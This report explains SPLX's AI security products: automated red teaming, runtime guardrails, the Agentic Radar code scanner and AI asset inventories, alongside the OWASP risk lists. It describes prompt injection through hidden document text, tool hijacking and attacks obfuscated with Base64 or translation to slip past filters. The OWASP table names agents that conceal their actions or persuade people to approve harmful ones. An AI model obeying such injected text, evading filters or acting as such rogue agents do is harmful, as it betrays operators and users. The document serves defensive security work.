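# SPLX's AI security products: automated red teaming, runtime guardrails and Agentic Radar

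## The company, its products and the risks they address

SPLX was a cybersecurity company that sold software for protecting applications that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its buyers were mostly the security teams of large organisations. In March 2025 the company, then called SplxAI, listed KPMG, Infobip, Brand Engagement Network and Glean among its customers. The software ran simulated attacks on a customer's application to find its weaknesses, filtered the messages going in and out once the application was in service, and inventoried the AI components in use across the organisation. Zscaler, a large American cloud-security company, bought SPLX in the autumn of 2025.

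### Why ordinary security testing misses these attacks

Suppose an online shop puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. The shop's developers write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. In it, they instruct the model to answer questions about orders, stay polite and never discuss supplier prices. They also connect the chatbot to company documents, so it can look up the returns policy, and to a few tools, which are small programs the model can call to fetch an order or send an email. When a customer types a question, the application combines the system prompt, the question and any relevant documents into one text and passes it to the model, which then replies or requests to run a tool.

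A conventional security test of this chatbot would look for faults in the code. The tester might type a fragment of database code into the chat window to see whether the database executes it, check the software libraries for known flaws, and try to open another customer's account without a password. Programmers have dependable defences against such attacks. For example, a properly written database query passes the user's words separately, so the database treats them only as data. A language model, however, receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, so a sentence in a customer's message can steer it much as a sentence in the system prompt does. Developers train models to give the operator's words priority, but the training only makes a stranger's instructions less likely to succeed.

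Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker can type it into the chat or hide it in something the model will read later. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Prompt Injection* gives the example of a document with a hidden line telling the model to disregard the user's request and list any confidential content it can see. In the shop, that document could be a PDF that a customer attaches to a complaint. The same guidance covers tool hijacking, in which the attacker manipulates the model into calling its tools with unsafe settings, for example to retrieve and share all customer records. A chatbot that can send email may therefore cause a data breach rather than just give a bad answer. Data can also leak without an attacker. For example, an innocent question may bring up a supplier price list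 that someone has filed among the customer-facing documents.

None of this requires faulty code, so a scanner that looks for it finds nothing. IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack*, a briefing for engineers, describes these as failures "that classical application security was not designed to catch". Testing for them is also laborious. A chatbot may refuse one request and comply with a paraphrase of it, and because models usually pick their words partly at random, the same message can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A tester therefore needs many variations of each attack and has to repeat them whenever the developers change the model or the system prompt. SPLX based its sales case on this difficulty. In its March 2025 announcement, SplxAI called manual testing unfeasible and five times as expensive as automated testing, but did not show how it arrived at that figure.

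### From founding to sale

Kristian Kamber and Ante Gojsalic founded SPLX in 2023, with Kamber as chief executive and Gojsalic as chief technology officer. *SPLX joins forces with Zscaler to secure the future of AI*, a statement from DNV, one of the company's investors, lists both as founders. The founding team included people who had worked at the network-equipment maker Cisco and at Zscaler, which later bought SPLX. They launched their platform in August 2024.

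In March 2025 the company raised $7 million in a seed round. LAUNCHub Ventures, a fund that backs start-ups in south-eastern and central-eastern Europe, led the round. Rain Capital, Inovo, Runtime Ventures, DNV Ventures and South Central Ventures also invested. The company's total funding came to about $9 million over two rounds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* (2025).

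On 30 July 2025 the company shortened its name from SplxAI to SPLX. When announcing the change, SPLX (2025) also reported 160% growth over the previous quarter and five new Fortune 500 customers. It had reported 127% quarterly growth in March. The company gave no revenue figure with either percentage, so neither shows how large the business was.

Zscaler (2025) announced its purchase of SPLX on 3 November 2025 without disclosing the price. It later reported, in a quarterly filing with the American securities regulator, that the deal had closed on 31 October for $40.6 million in cash. SPLX employees who moved to Zscaler could also receive restricted shares worth $16.6 million if they stayed. Zscaler provisionally valued SPLX's technology at $13.0 million and its customer relationships at $1.1 million. It booked a further $32.2 million as goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value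 of the net assets, and attributed this mainly to the workforce and the expected benefits of combining the two businesses. These are accounting estimates, but they suggest that Zscaler paid more for the team and its prospects than for the finished product, and that SPLX's customer base was still small. For comparison, Zscaler bought Red Canary, a company that detects and responds to intrusions, for $651.4 million in the same quarter.

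Zscaler's main product is the Zero Trust Exchange, a cloud service that sits between users, devices and applications and controls their connections. According to CRN's *Zscaler Acquires SPLX To Boost AI Security, Governance*, Zscaler's chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, told a trade magazine the month before the acquisition that AI security would be the company's "third big area". Kovacs, in *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX*, counted nine acquisitions of AI-security specialists that year, with other large security firms such as Check Point, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Tenable among the buyers.

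### The products in order of launch

The August 2024 platform was a tool for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. SPLX later called this module Probe. It sends simulated attacks to an AI application and records which succeed. The shop in the example would run Probe before opening the chatbot to customers and again after each change.

Agentic Radar followed in early 2025 as a free, open-source program. It is for agentic workflows, programs in which one or more language-model agents call tools and pass work to each other. The shop might have one agent that reads complaints, a second that checks orders and a third that issues refunds. Agentic Radar examines the source code without running it (static analysis) and maps the agents, their tools and possible weak points. The map includes MCP servers, which offer tools or data to AI agents through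 a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Each server that an agent uses is another outside source of text and actions. In April 2025 SplxAI announced that it would build Agentic Radar into its commercial platform within 30 days.

SplxAI released AI Runtime Protection on 30 July 2025, alongside its new name, SPLX. The product consists of guardrails, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs while the application is in use and can block them. Until then, the company had sold mainly testing. Four months earlier, it had complained that the guardrails already on the market were often poorly trained, and so either too permissive or too strict.

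SPLX released AI Asset Management, its last major launch before the sale, on 10 September 2025. The product compiles an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), an inventory of the models, agents, tools and servers that an organisation's AI systems use, and checks these components for known weaknesses. It grew out of Agentic Radar. When SPLX announced the launch, Gojsalic said Agentic Radar would continue as a separate open-source project.

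Besides these four, the platform had several smaller functions. Prompt hardening, the most relevant to the rest of this report, uses red teaming results to rewrite a system prompt so that the model resists attacks better. SPLX's product overview also listed security ratings of commercial and open models, a monitor that searches past conversation logs for signs of abuse, and reports that match the weaknesses found to published security frameworks.

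### The OWASP lists of risks

The frameworks SPLX used most prominently come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks ten security risks of applications that run on large language models (LLMs). Hundreds of security specialists contribute to it. The list is for developers, software architects and security teams, and includes attack scenarios and countermeasures to help them decide what to fix first (OWASP, 2026).

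OWASP published the first edition of its LLM Top 10 in 2023 and the latest in August 2026. The 2025 edition was current when SPLX released Agentic Radar and the products that followed, so SPLX's material follows that edition's order. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but changed the position of eight and renamed one.

| Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
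|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text from a user or a document changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes personal, financial or other confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or add-on from outside contains a flaw or a malicious change |
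| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the training data or the model, and so its answers |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, disrupts the service or lets an attacker copy the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A false but credible output leads a person or a program to a wrong decision |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | Users can extract the system prompt, tool descriptions or other text meant only for the model |
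| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the index that finds documents by meaning let an attacker plant or extract content |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Another program runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

OWASP based the order of its 2026 list mostly on practitioners' opinions. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents for one quarter. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

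According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's explanation for the low count of successful prompt injection attacks in public databases is that security teams work hard to stop them. That is plausible, but the count would look the same if the attack were rarer in practice than specialists fear. This matters for SPLX because its tests and guardrails address prompt injection more directly than any other threat.

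OWASP's advice on prompt injection starts with limiting what the model can do, on the assumption that an attacker will sooner or later get past its instructions. The online shop would first remove the chatbot's ability to email customer records to arbitrary addresses. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that developers should also keep passwords out of the system prompt and assume that it can be discovered.

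In February 2025 OWASP published *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, a catalogue of the ways autonomous agents can fail or be attacked. Agentic Radar linked its findings to this guide that April. A ranked list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, followed in December 2025, about five weeks after Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX. OWASP's LLM top ten treats the model as one component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor that uses tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who helped lead the work, introduced the entries in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and tied most of them to real incidents.

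| Code | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions turn the agent to an attacker's purpose |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a destructive way |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent operate far beyond its intended scope |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component, such as an MCP server, that the agent loads while running |
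| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Instructions in ordinary language end with the system running an attacker's code |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False content in the agent's memory alters its behaviour long afterwards |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One false signal spreads through linked systems and does more damage at each step |
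| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | Confident, polished explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent conceals what it does or acts on aims that nobody gave it |

Both lists classify risks and do not certify security products. When a vendor links a finding to "LLM01", it is using OWASP's category for prompt injection, but OWASP has not checked how well the vendor's tool detects prompt injection. The announcement by Sotiropoulos and colleagues lists "certification" as one of the rewards in an "Agentic Adoption Challenge", but the challenge is for organisations that put the agentic list into practice.

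## From simulated attacks to runtime guardrails

In Probe, the target is the application under test, here the online shop's chatbot. The shop's security team starts a test run with one or more probes. Each probe is a set of automated tests for one kind of vulnerability, such as leakage of the system prompt, and each test case in the set is one simulated attack.

### Setting up the test

The team first connects Probe to the chatbot. According to the product's manual, which now carries Zscaler's name, Probe can connect through an application's programming interface, through a service such as Slack or WhatsApp, through a development platform such as Dify, or directly to a language model. For a programming interface, the team enters the web address that receives customers' messages, marks where Probe should insert the attack, and specifies where the chatbot's answer appears in the response. Probe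 then sends a trial message, and the team can continue only if the connection works.

To connect Probe directly to a model, the team pastes in the system prompt, and the test covers little more than the model and that prompt. It leaves out the shop's document search, its order-lookup tool and any filters. Connecting Probe to the finished application includes them, so the results are better evidence of what customers will encounter.

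The team then describes the target's purpose and chooses one of four types, based on whether the target is public or internal and whether it searches documents. The type sets each probe's default weight. Probe writes its attacks in English and translates some into the languages the team selects from about 60 others. If the chatbot accepts images, voice or documents, Probe can attack through those too. The team can also upload the documents the chatbot consults, up to 5 MB, so that Probe can check answers against them.

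The team next sets up the probes, which fall into four standard categories: security, safety, hallucination and trustworthiness, and business alignment. Business alignment covers matters such as whether the chatbot recommends a competitor. The team fills in a form for each probe, for example with the parts of the system prompt that must stay secret or the topics the chatbot should avoid. If no standard probe covers a risk, the team can build a custom one by describing allowed and banned behaviour. A coverage setting (basic, medium or extended) controls how thorough the tests are. Broader coverage takes longer, and every probe run uses credits that the customer has bought.

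### How Probe builds an attack

A language model writes the attacks, drawing on a database that SPLX compiled from hacking contests, open-source data and its own research. According to SPLX's *Test Case Parametrization*, each test case combines a strategy, a red teamer and a variation.

The strategy determines how the conversation is structured. In the simplest one, every attempt starts a new conversation, and the attacking model has no record of earlier attempts. A "multi shot" strategy also starts new conversations but gives the attacking model the history, so it can adjust its approach. In a delayed attack, Probe sends ordinary messages first and hostile ones later in the same conversation. In a "tree of attack", the attacking model looks for weaknesses in its attempts and uses what it finds to improve the next ones.

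The red teamer is the set of instructions for the model that writes the messages. One red teamer imitates an ordinary customer, which can expose faults that people would run into by accident. Another imitates a skilled attacker.

The variation changes a message after the model writes it and before the target receives it. Probe may translate the text, join its words together or encode it in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. SPLX says it does this because the altered message may be more likely to succeed and a security filter may be less likely to recognise it as an attack.

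In an invented example, a probe with 3 strategies, 2 red teamers and 5 variations has 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 possible combinations, and a sixth variation would add six more. SPLX does not state that Probe runs every combination. Probe may run the same attack several times, numbering each attempt, which helps because a model's answers vary. Thirty passes would still be weaker evidence than 30 passes on unrelated attacks, because many of the cases differ only in encoding or language, and one well-learned refusal could account for most of the passes.

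### Who decides that an attack succeeded

After the conversation, an automated detector judges the result. SplxAI defined three possible outcomes in an earlier edition of the manual. "Passed" means the test did not detect the vulnerability, "failed" means it did, and "error" means there was a problem communicating with the target. Probe keeps the conversation and adds an explanation of the verdict.

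The detector can record a leak that did not happen or miss a real one. Suppose a test case tries to extract the shop's system prompt and the chatbot invents a plausible set of rules. A detector that does not compare the answer with the real prompt may record a leak. If the chatbot instead reveals supplier prices in a paraphrase or spreads them over several replies, a detector that looks for particular words would record a pass.

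Some weaknesses are easier to judge, such as cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code. According to SPLX's *September 2025* (2025), the probe for this weakness records a failure when the chatbot reproduces the hostile code exactly or almost exactly. However, the reply does damage only if the shop's website runs the code instead of displaying it as text.

Users can also introduce errors. A team can give Probe the exact wording of the chatbot's standard reply when a filter blocks a message, or a search pattern that matches it, and Probe then marks any test case with that reply as passed. A careless pattern that accepts any reply containing "sorry" could pass a chatbot that apologises and then reveals the price list.

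False alarms matter most when the chatbot is already well defended. If 20 attacks succeed in a run of 1,000 test cases, and the detector catches all 20 but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 980, it adds about 20 false failures, so about half of the reported weaknesses would not exist. SPLX gives no error rate for its detectors in the manual, so a careful team would read a sample of the conversations, including some that passed. Probe makes this review easier by converting encoded or translated messages back into readable text.

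### Failure rates and scores

Error cases complicate even a simple percentage. Suppose the 30 test cases from the example produce 6 failures, 18 passes and 6 errors:

| Method | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors counted in the total | 6 ÷ 30 | 20% |
| Errors excluded | 6 ÷ 24 | 25% |
| Every error assumed to hide a successful attack | 12 ÷ 30 | 40% |

The first method counts an attack that never took place as one the chatbot withstood. The second assumes the missing cases would have turned out like the others, which may be false. If all six errors came from long conversations that exceeded the shop's limit on requests, the run would provide little evidence about delayed attacks. A filter that cuts the connection instead of sending a refusal might also produce errors, even though it stopped the attack.

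SplxAI's earlier manual was inconsistent on this point. It coloured the diagram for a single probe by the percentage of executed cases that failed, and the diagram for a whole test run by the ratio of failed to passed cases. SPLX's *July 2025* (2025) announced a "failure rate" for both views without defining it. The company did make errors easier to see, adding them to reports in September 2025 and to data exports in January 2026. Since March 2026, according to SPLX's *04.03.2026* (2026), users have been able to resume an interrupted probe and retry the attacks that ended in an error.

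Probe also condenses the results into scores from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. According to SPLX's *Probe Overview*, a score below 30 means critical risk, from 30 high risk, from 60 medium risk and from 80 low risk. Each category of probes has its own score, and the overall score combines them. A category score depends on the number of failed test cases, their severity, their expected probability and the risk priority of each probe, which users can set to low, medium, high or critical.

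SPLX lists these factors in the manual but gives no formula, so customers cannot recalculate a score or tell how far one severe failure outweighs several minor ones. The direction of the scale has also caused confusion. Until May 2025, Probe showed a risk score, on which lower was better. SPLX's *May 2025* (2025) announced the performance scores that replaced it. In Zscaler's manual, riskier findings still "increase the score", which makes sense only on the old scale.

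Users can change the priorities, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same priorities. To illustrate with an invented formula, suppose the shop's chatbot withstands 50% of attempts to extract its system prompt and 90% of attempts to draw it off topic, and the score is a weighted average of the two. If leakage counts three times as much as straying off topic, the chatbot scores (3 × 50 + 90) ÷ 4 = 60, near the bottom of the medium band. With the weights reversed, the same chatbot scores (50 + 3 × 90) ÷ 4 = 80, which is low risk.

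Even with fixed priorities, changes in the overall score need interpretation. It uses the latest run of each probe, so it can mix results from different weeks and different versions of the chatbot. SPLX also keeps adding attacks to its database, so a falling score may mean that the tests have become harder.

For these reasons the individual test cases are more useful than the score. The team can download a report with the results of each probe and suggested fixes, export the test cases as data, or open a ticket in a project-management tool such as Jira. In July 2025 SPLX said that a large run can yield thousands of successful attacks, and introduced Analyze with AI, which summarises them and proposes which problems to deal with first. The summary is also generated by a model, and any mistakes by the detector carry over into it.

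### Hardening the system prompt

The easiest fix is to rewrite the chatbot's instructions. In Probe's prompt-hardening tool, the team selects one or more probes from a list showing each probe's percentage of failed cases, then pastes in the current system prompt. The tool uses the results to generate a new version, displays the differences and saves the change to a history. If the chatbot kept praising a rival shop, for instance, the new prompt might stress that the chatbot must not mention or recommend competitors.

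The team still has to copy the new prompt into the application and run the probes again. Better results on the same probes are encouraging but expected, since the tool wrote the prompt to address those weaknesses. Probes that weren't used in the rewriting make a fairer test. Ordinary customer questions do too, because a prompt full of prohibitions can make a chatbot refuse reasonable requests. The team can upload such questions with their correct answers to Probe, which rephrases the questions and checks the replies.

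Even a hardened prompt will not stop every attack, so the shop needs a second line of defence.

### Filtering live conversations

AI Runtime Protection, the guardrail product that SPLX launched in July 2025, worked outside the model. According to SPLX's *Connect AI Runtime Protection Service*, the application sent the service each customer message before passing it to the model, and each model reply before showing it to the customer. Each time, the service returned a verdict of safe or flagged. SPLX's sample code only prints the verdict, so the shop's developers had to write the code that withholds a flagged message, even though SPLX advertised the product as a firewall that blocks attacks.

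The service looked for violations of a policy, which was a set of rules against jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions), leaks of the system prompt, off-topic conversation and other problems. In September 2025 SPLX added rules for personal data, harmful content, links to unapproved websites and patterns that customers define themselves, and in November it added one for profanity. At least some of the rules used Llama, Meta's family of downloadable language models.

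The shop could protect its system prompt by marking the confidential parts and adding "canary words", which should never appear in a reply and so reveal a leak if they do. It could set off-topic rules by describing the unwanted subjects in plain language. One example in SPLX's manual is a rule against discussing cryptocurrency investments.

Many rules gave a message a similarity score and compared it with a threshold between 0 and 1. According to SPLX's *Configure AI Runtime Policy*, a lower threshold is stricter. A message that scores 0.6 triggers a rule set at 0.5 but not one set at 0.7. Harmless messages can also score highly. A customer who asks whether the shop's suppliers pay fair wages uses some of the same words as someone trying to extract supplier prices. A threshold might therefore stop both messages if it is strict, or let both through if it is lenient.

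SPLX provided a playground for testing a policy before deploying it and a log to help adjust it afterwards. According to SPLX's *Messages*, the log records each message, the rules that checked it, their thresholds and similarity scores, the verdict and how long the check took. A team could look up why the service had flagged a harmless question and loosen the rule responsible.

SplxAI's *January 2025* (2025) introduced an earlier function, Log Analysis, for uploading a chatbot's past conversations and running Probe's detectors on them. It could not stop an attack, but it searched what real users had written, whereas Probe generates its own conversations. The detectors may well miss the same attacks in the records that they miss in tests.

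SPLX promised that AI Runtime Protection would work with "near-zero latency". Neither the July 2025 announcement nor the product's sales page, *AI Runtime Protection*, includes a measurement to support this. The omission is surprising, since the service timed every check. The delay matters because the application may have to wait twice, once for the check on the customer's message and once for the check on the reply.

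SPLX also gave no false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the service flags, in either place. It wrote only that customers could reduce false positives by adjusting the thresholds and listing behaviour they know to be safe. If the service wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, a shop of that size would get about 200 false alarms a day from 10,000 harmless exchanges, each with a question and an answer. Without such figures, buyers could not compare the product with a rival's and had to test it on their own traffic.

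### Turning test results into guardrail rules

Writing a guardrail policy by hand means reading the test results and guessing at suitable settings. On 24 November 2025, three weeks after Zscaler announced the purchase, SPLX released a tool to automate this. SPLX's *Introducing Policy Generator* (2025) describes how the tool combines the results of selected probes with the settings the team gave them. If the shop's chatbot leaks its system prompt under test, the tool can switch on a rule against leaks and fill in the confidential passages and canary words that the team entered for the probe. It then translates the rules into the format of the customer's guardrail product.

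The generator relies on Probe's results and accepts only probes that have completed a run and have a corresponding guardrail rule. Weaknesses outside that group need another remedy. If the detector wrongly recorded failures, the generator may also produce a rule that blocks something harmless. The sensible next step is to run Probe again with the guardrail switched on to see whether the rules stop attacks, and to send ordinary questions through it to see whether customers can still get answers.

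At launch, the generator supplied rules to SPLX's own AI Runtime Protection. The December 2025 release notes announced support for AWS Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's filters for models on its cloud service, although SPLX had already advertised that option in November. SPLX's *January 2026* (2026) then announced support for AI Guard, Zscaler's AI firewall. To use it, an administrator permits the connection in AI Guard, generates input and output rules from the test results, imports them, and completes the settings in AI Guard, which then enforces the rules.

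SPLX's *August 2025* (2025) listed its guardrails, AI Runtime Protection, as one of the platform's four main modules, and in March 2026 the manual still offered them as a destination for generated policies. By July 2026 the manual's index, SplxAI's *AI Security Docs*, listed no pages on AI Runtime Protection or Log Analysis. SPLX's current *Policy Generator* page lists only the Amazon and Zscaler products as destinations.

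The obvious explanation is that AI Guard replaced AI Runtime Protection, though the manual does not say so. Zscaler had little reason to maintain two products that do the same job, and MSP Channel's *Zscaler acquires SPLX, strengthens AI security leadership* had listed runtime guardrails among the SPLX technology that would go into Zscaler's platform. The manual also does not say whether AI Guard uses any of SPLX's detection technology or whether existing customers kept the old service, so what SPLX wrote about its thresholds and rules may not apply to AI Guard.

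The connection between testing and filtering survived the sale. Techzine's *Zscaler protects the entire AI lifecycle after acquiring SPLX* had called the speed of product integration the real test of the deal, and Probe's results could feed AI Guard within three months of the deal's closing. Zscaler has continued to develop AI Guard. Since December 2026, it has also inspected audio files for sensitive information and hidden instructions before the files reach an AI model, according to Lagonsin's *Zscaler extends AI Guard to inspect audio before tools* (2026).

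## Agentic Radar and the discovery of AI assets

Probe tests the online shop's chatbot from outside by sending it messages, while Agentic Radar reads the source code. SplxAI released Agentic Radar on 10 March 2025 for people who build or test agentic workflows. According to SplxAI's *Introducing Agentic Radar* (2025), testing agents from outside is not enough, and a tester who knows how the agents and tools fit together can choose more specific attacks.

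### How the scan works

Suppose the shop wrote its three agents, for complaints, orders and refunds, with the OpenAI Agents SDK, a Python toolkit for building agents. A developer would start a scan with a command such as `agentic-radar scan openai-agents -i shop -o report.html`, which specifies the framework, the code folder and the report file. The developer has to specify the framework because the scanner searches the code for agent definitions, and each framework defines agents differently.

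In *OpenAI Agents SDK*, Srzić (2025) demonstrates the scan on an airline's customer-service workflow. A triage agent receives every request and passes it either to an agent that answers common questions or to one that changes seat bookings. In the SDK, developers create an agent by giving it a name, instructions, and lists of tools and agents it can hand a customer to. They turn a function into a tool by writing `@function_tool` above it. From this code, Agentic Radar can establish that the seat-booking agent has a tool called `update_seat` and that the triage agent can hand customers to either of the other two.

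The program then draws a graph, with agents and tools as points and their connections as lines, and lists any MCP servers it has found. In the airline's workflow, both specialist agents can also hand a customer back to the triage agent, so the graph contains two loops. Srzić names endless handoffs as one of the risks that Agentic Radar can reveal, but the graph shows only that a loop is possible. Whether a customer gets stuck in one depends on the models' outputs during the conversation. SplxAI's *Scanning AutoGen Workflows with Agentic Radar* (2025) claims that the program "captures this dynamic process" of agents working together, which overstates what it can do, since it never runs the code.

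Agentic Radar then matches the tools to known vulnerabilities. For each match, the report describes how an attacker could exploit such a tool, gives the related OWASP category and suggests fixes. The program seems to take these details from a fixed list, since the change log in Safety CLI's *Agentic-radar* mentions a correction to a "vulnerabilities JSON", a structured data file. If so, two shops with the same web-search tool would get the same warning, even if one restricted the search to its own site.

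A match therefore points to a possible weakness but does not show that an attack works. The scan can also miss real faults. In Srzić's demonstration code, `update_seat` accepts any booking number without checking that it belongs to the customer. A programmer reading the function would quickly notice the missing check, but a general list of weaknesses is unlikely to cover a fault in one airline's own code.

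The report also lists the protections that each agent already has. In SplxAI's *Harden the System Prompts in AI Workflows with Agentic Radar* (2025), a developer scans a customer-support agent, replaces its system prompt with a hardened version and scans it again. The second report lists partial protection against jailbreaks and leaks of personal data. Nobody attacked the agent between the scans, so the improvement reflects the new wording rather than a measured change in behaviour.

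### Testing a running workflow

Agentic Radar has a second command, `test`, that does attack the agents, but it works with only one framework. The program's page in the public index of Python software, PyPI's *Agentic Radar*, lists what each framework supports:

| Framework | Scan | MCP server detection | Prompt hardening | Runtime test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
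| CrewAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AutoGen | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| n8n | Yes | Yes | No | No |

SplxAI concentrated on AgentChat, one of several variants of Microsoft's AutoGen framework. Users build n8n workflows on a visual canvas, so the scanner reads the configuration file that n8n produces. In the spring of 2025, SplxAI also planned to support the PydanticAI and Dify frameworks, but neither is on the final list.

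The `test` command starts the workflow and sends it hostile inputs. The built-in tests cover prompt injection, leaks of personal data, harmful content and fake news. Developers can add their own by writing a name, an input and a condition for success in a text file. In the documentation's example, the input is "Mention A." and the attack succeeds if the agent mentions A. A second language model, which the documentation calls an "oracle LLM", checks whether the reply meets the condition.

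If the agent answers "A", it fails the test. If it answers "I'm not allowed to mention A", it also fails under a literal reading of the condition, although it was trying to refuse. The shop would need a more careful condition, such as "the agent reveals a price that a supplier charges". The results table shows each input and reply with a short explanation of the verdict, so a developer can catch such mistakes.

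The command runs the real workflow, so a successful attack on the refund agent could issue a real refund. The shop should test a copy without access to live accounts.

The two commands also differ in what data leaves the developer's computer. The scan and the vulnerability matching run locally, and the code stays on the computer. Prompt hardening can send the agents' system prompts to an outside model, which matters if the prompts contain confidential rules. The `test` command requires a key for OpenAI's models, from either OpenAI or Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the judging model presumably receives the agents' replies there. In a March 2025 copy of the documentation in ecosyste.ms' *splx-ai/agentic-radar*, SplxAI still promised that everything ran locally. It later limited that promise to the main functions.

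### The scan of ConNect

The best-documented use of Agentic Radar was at a hackathon in Warsaw on 25 April 2025, where 40 teams had 24 hours to build a project with the OpenAI Agents SDK. SplxAI sponsored the event, and according to its *OpenAI Used Agentic Radar to Judge Europe’s Largest AI Hackathon* (2025), the judges used the scanner, among other tools, to score the projects. The most complex project was ConNect, an application that plans activities and creates illustrated stories for parents and children. The scan found 17 agents and 9 tools in ConNect and reported more than 20 vulnerabilities.

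Anyone with the code can easily verify the numbers of agents and tools by looking up their definitions. The number of vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. SplxAI explained that most of ConNect's agents had no guardrails or protection against misuse, but it did not report any attack on the application. The scan is evidence of missing protections, but it does not show how easily someone could have made ConNect produce a harmful story.

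SplxAI published the same figures for 19 other projects. Grouping all 20 by their number of agents suggests how the scanner arrived at its totals:

| Agents in the project | Projects | Tools | Reported risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 to 3 | 6 in every project |
| 3 | 7 | 0 to 9 | 12 to 18 |
| 4 or more | 8 | 0 to 9 | "20+" in every project |

The simplest explanation is that the scanner checked every agent for the same six protections and counted each missing one as a risk. A project with three agents could then have at most 3 × 6 = 18 risks. Three projects had 18, two of them with nine tools and one with a single tool, so the total doesn't seem to depend on the number of tools. Likewise, ConNect could have had up to 17 × 6 = 102 risks, and we can infer little from "more than 20" except that it had at least four agents.

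Such a total doesn't measure danger well. The shop could cut its total from 18 to 6 by merging its three agents into one. But the merged agent would both read complaints and issue refunds, so an instruction hidden in a complaint would reach the refund tool more directly.

SplxAI's summary of the event is also inconsistent. It states that 98% of the teams, which would be 39 of the 40, added no protection beyond the model's own, but that 20%, which would be eight teams, had some safeguard against intentional misuse. Most teams had left out the OpenAI Agents SDK's built-in guardrails, mainly because these made results less accurate and caused more wrongful refusals in early tests. The scanner's results don't show whether a missing guardrail was a deliberate choice or an oversight.

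### From one folder to a company-wide inventory

Agentic Radar is useful to a developer who knows which folder to scan, but a large company's security team may not know which departments are building with AI. At the launch of AI Asset Management in September 2025, Kamber said this was true of most enterprises, according to SiliconANGLE's *SPLX launches AI Asset Management to map and secure enterprise AI stacks* (2025).

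The team first connects the product to the company's account on GitHub or GitLab, where developers store and share code. According to SPLX's *Connect Environments*, connecting to GitLab requires a key with read-only access to the code. On GitHub, the company installs an app. The team can then run separate scans for models, workflows and MCP servers.

The model scan lists each model with its maker and the file where its name appears. SPLX's *AI Workflows* explains that the workflow scan reuses Agentic Radar. The scan produces the same kind of graph and tool warnings, and shows each agent's model and system prompt next to a hardened version of the prompt.

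Besides reading code, the MCP scan contacts the remote servers it finds and lists the tools and other resources they offer, according to SPLX's *MCP Servers*. It also flags problems such as a tool that accepts unrestricted queries. Some servers require a password or similar credentials, and until the team supplies them, the inventory shows only that those servers exist. SPLX advertised MCP scanning at the launch but did not add a dedicated page for it until three months later, according to SPLX's *December 2025* (2025).

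Together, the scans produce the AI-BOM. If a security researcher found a flaw in one of the shop's MCP servers, the team could look up which applications use that server instead of asking every developer.

The product also helps the team decide which models to allow. According to SPLX's *Models*, each model is marked as unreviewed, in review, unwanted or approved. Any status except "approved" automatically creates an issue, so a long list of issues may mean only that nobody has reviewed the models yet.

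To help with the review, the platform links models to their scores in SPLX's own security, safety and business benchmarks. These scores cover only the model, not the shop's finished chatbot. Some models have no score, and new ones may not be scored right away. SPLX added results for GPT-4.1 in September 2025, five months after OpenAI released it.

### What a scan of the code can miss

SPLX promised much more in its marketing than its manual describes. On its sales page, *AI Asset Managament*, it offered to detect "every LLM, AI workflow, MCP server, and guardrail" and produce a complete AI-BOM. It advertised connections to cloud providers, AI platforms and data platforms, but the manual describes support only for GitHub and GitLab. It also advertised continuous code scanning, but according to SPLX's *Scan For AI Assets*, a user has to select what to scan and click a button, then do so again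 to keep the inventory up to date.

Even a perfect scan of the shop's code would leave gaps. An employee who pastes customers' emails into a public chatbot leaves no trace in the code, and neither does a supplier that adds an AI assistant to the shop's accounting software. Developers often keep a model's name in a server setting, so the code may not show which model the application uses. Agents built without a framework the scanner recognises are also harder to find.

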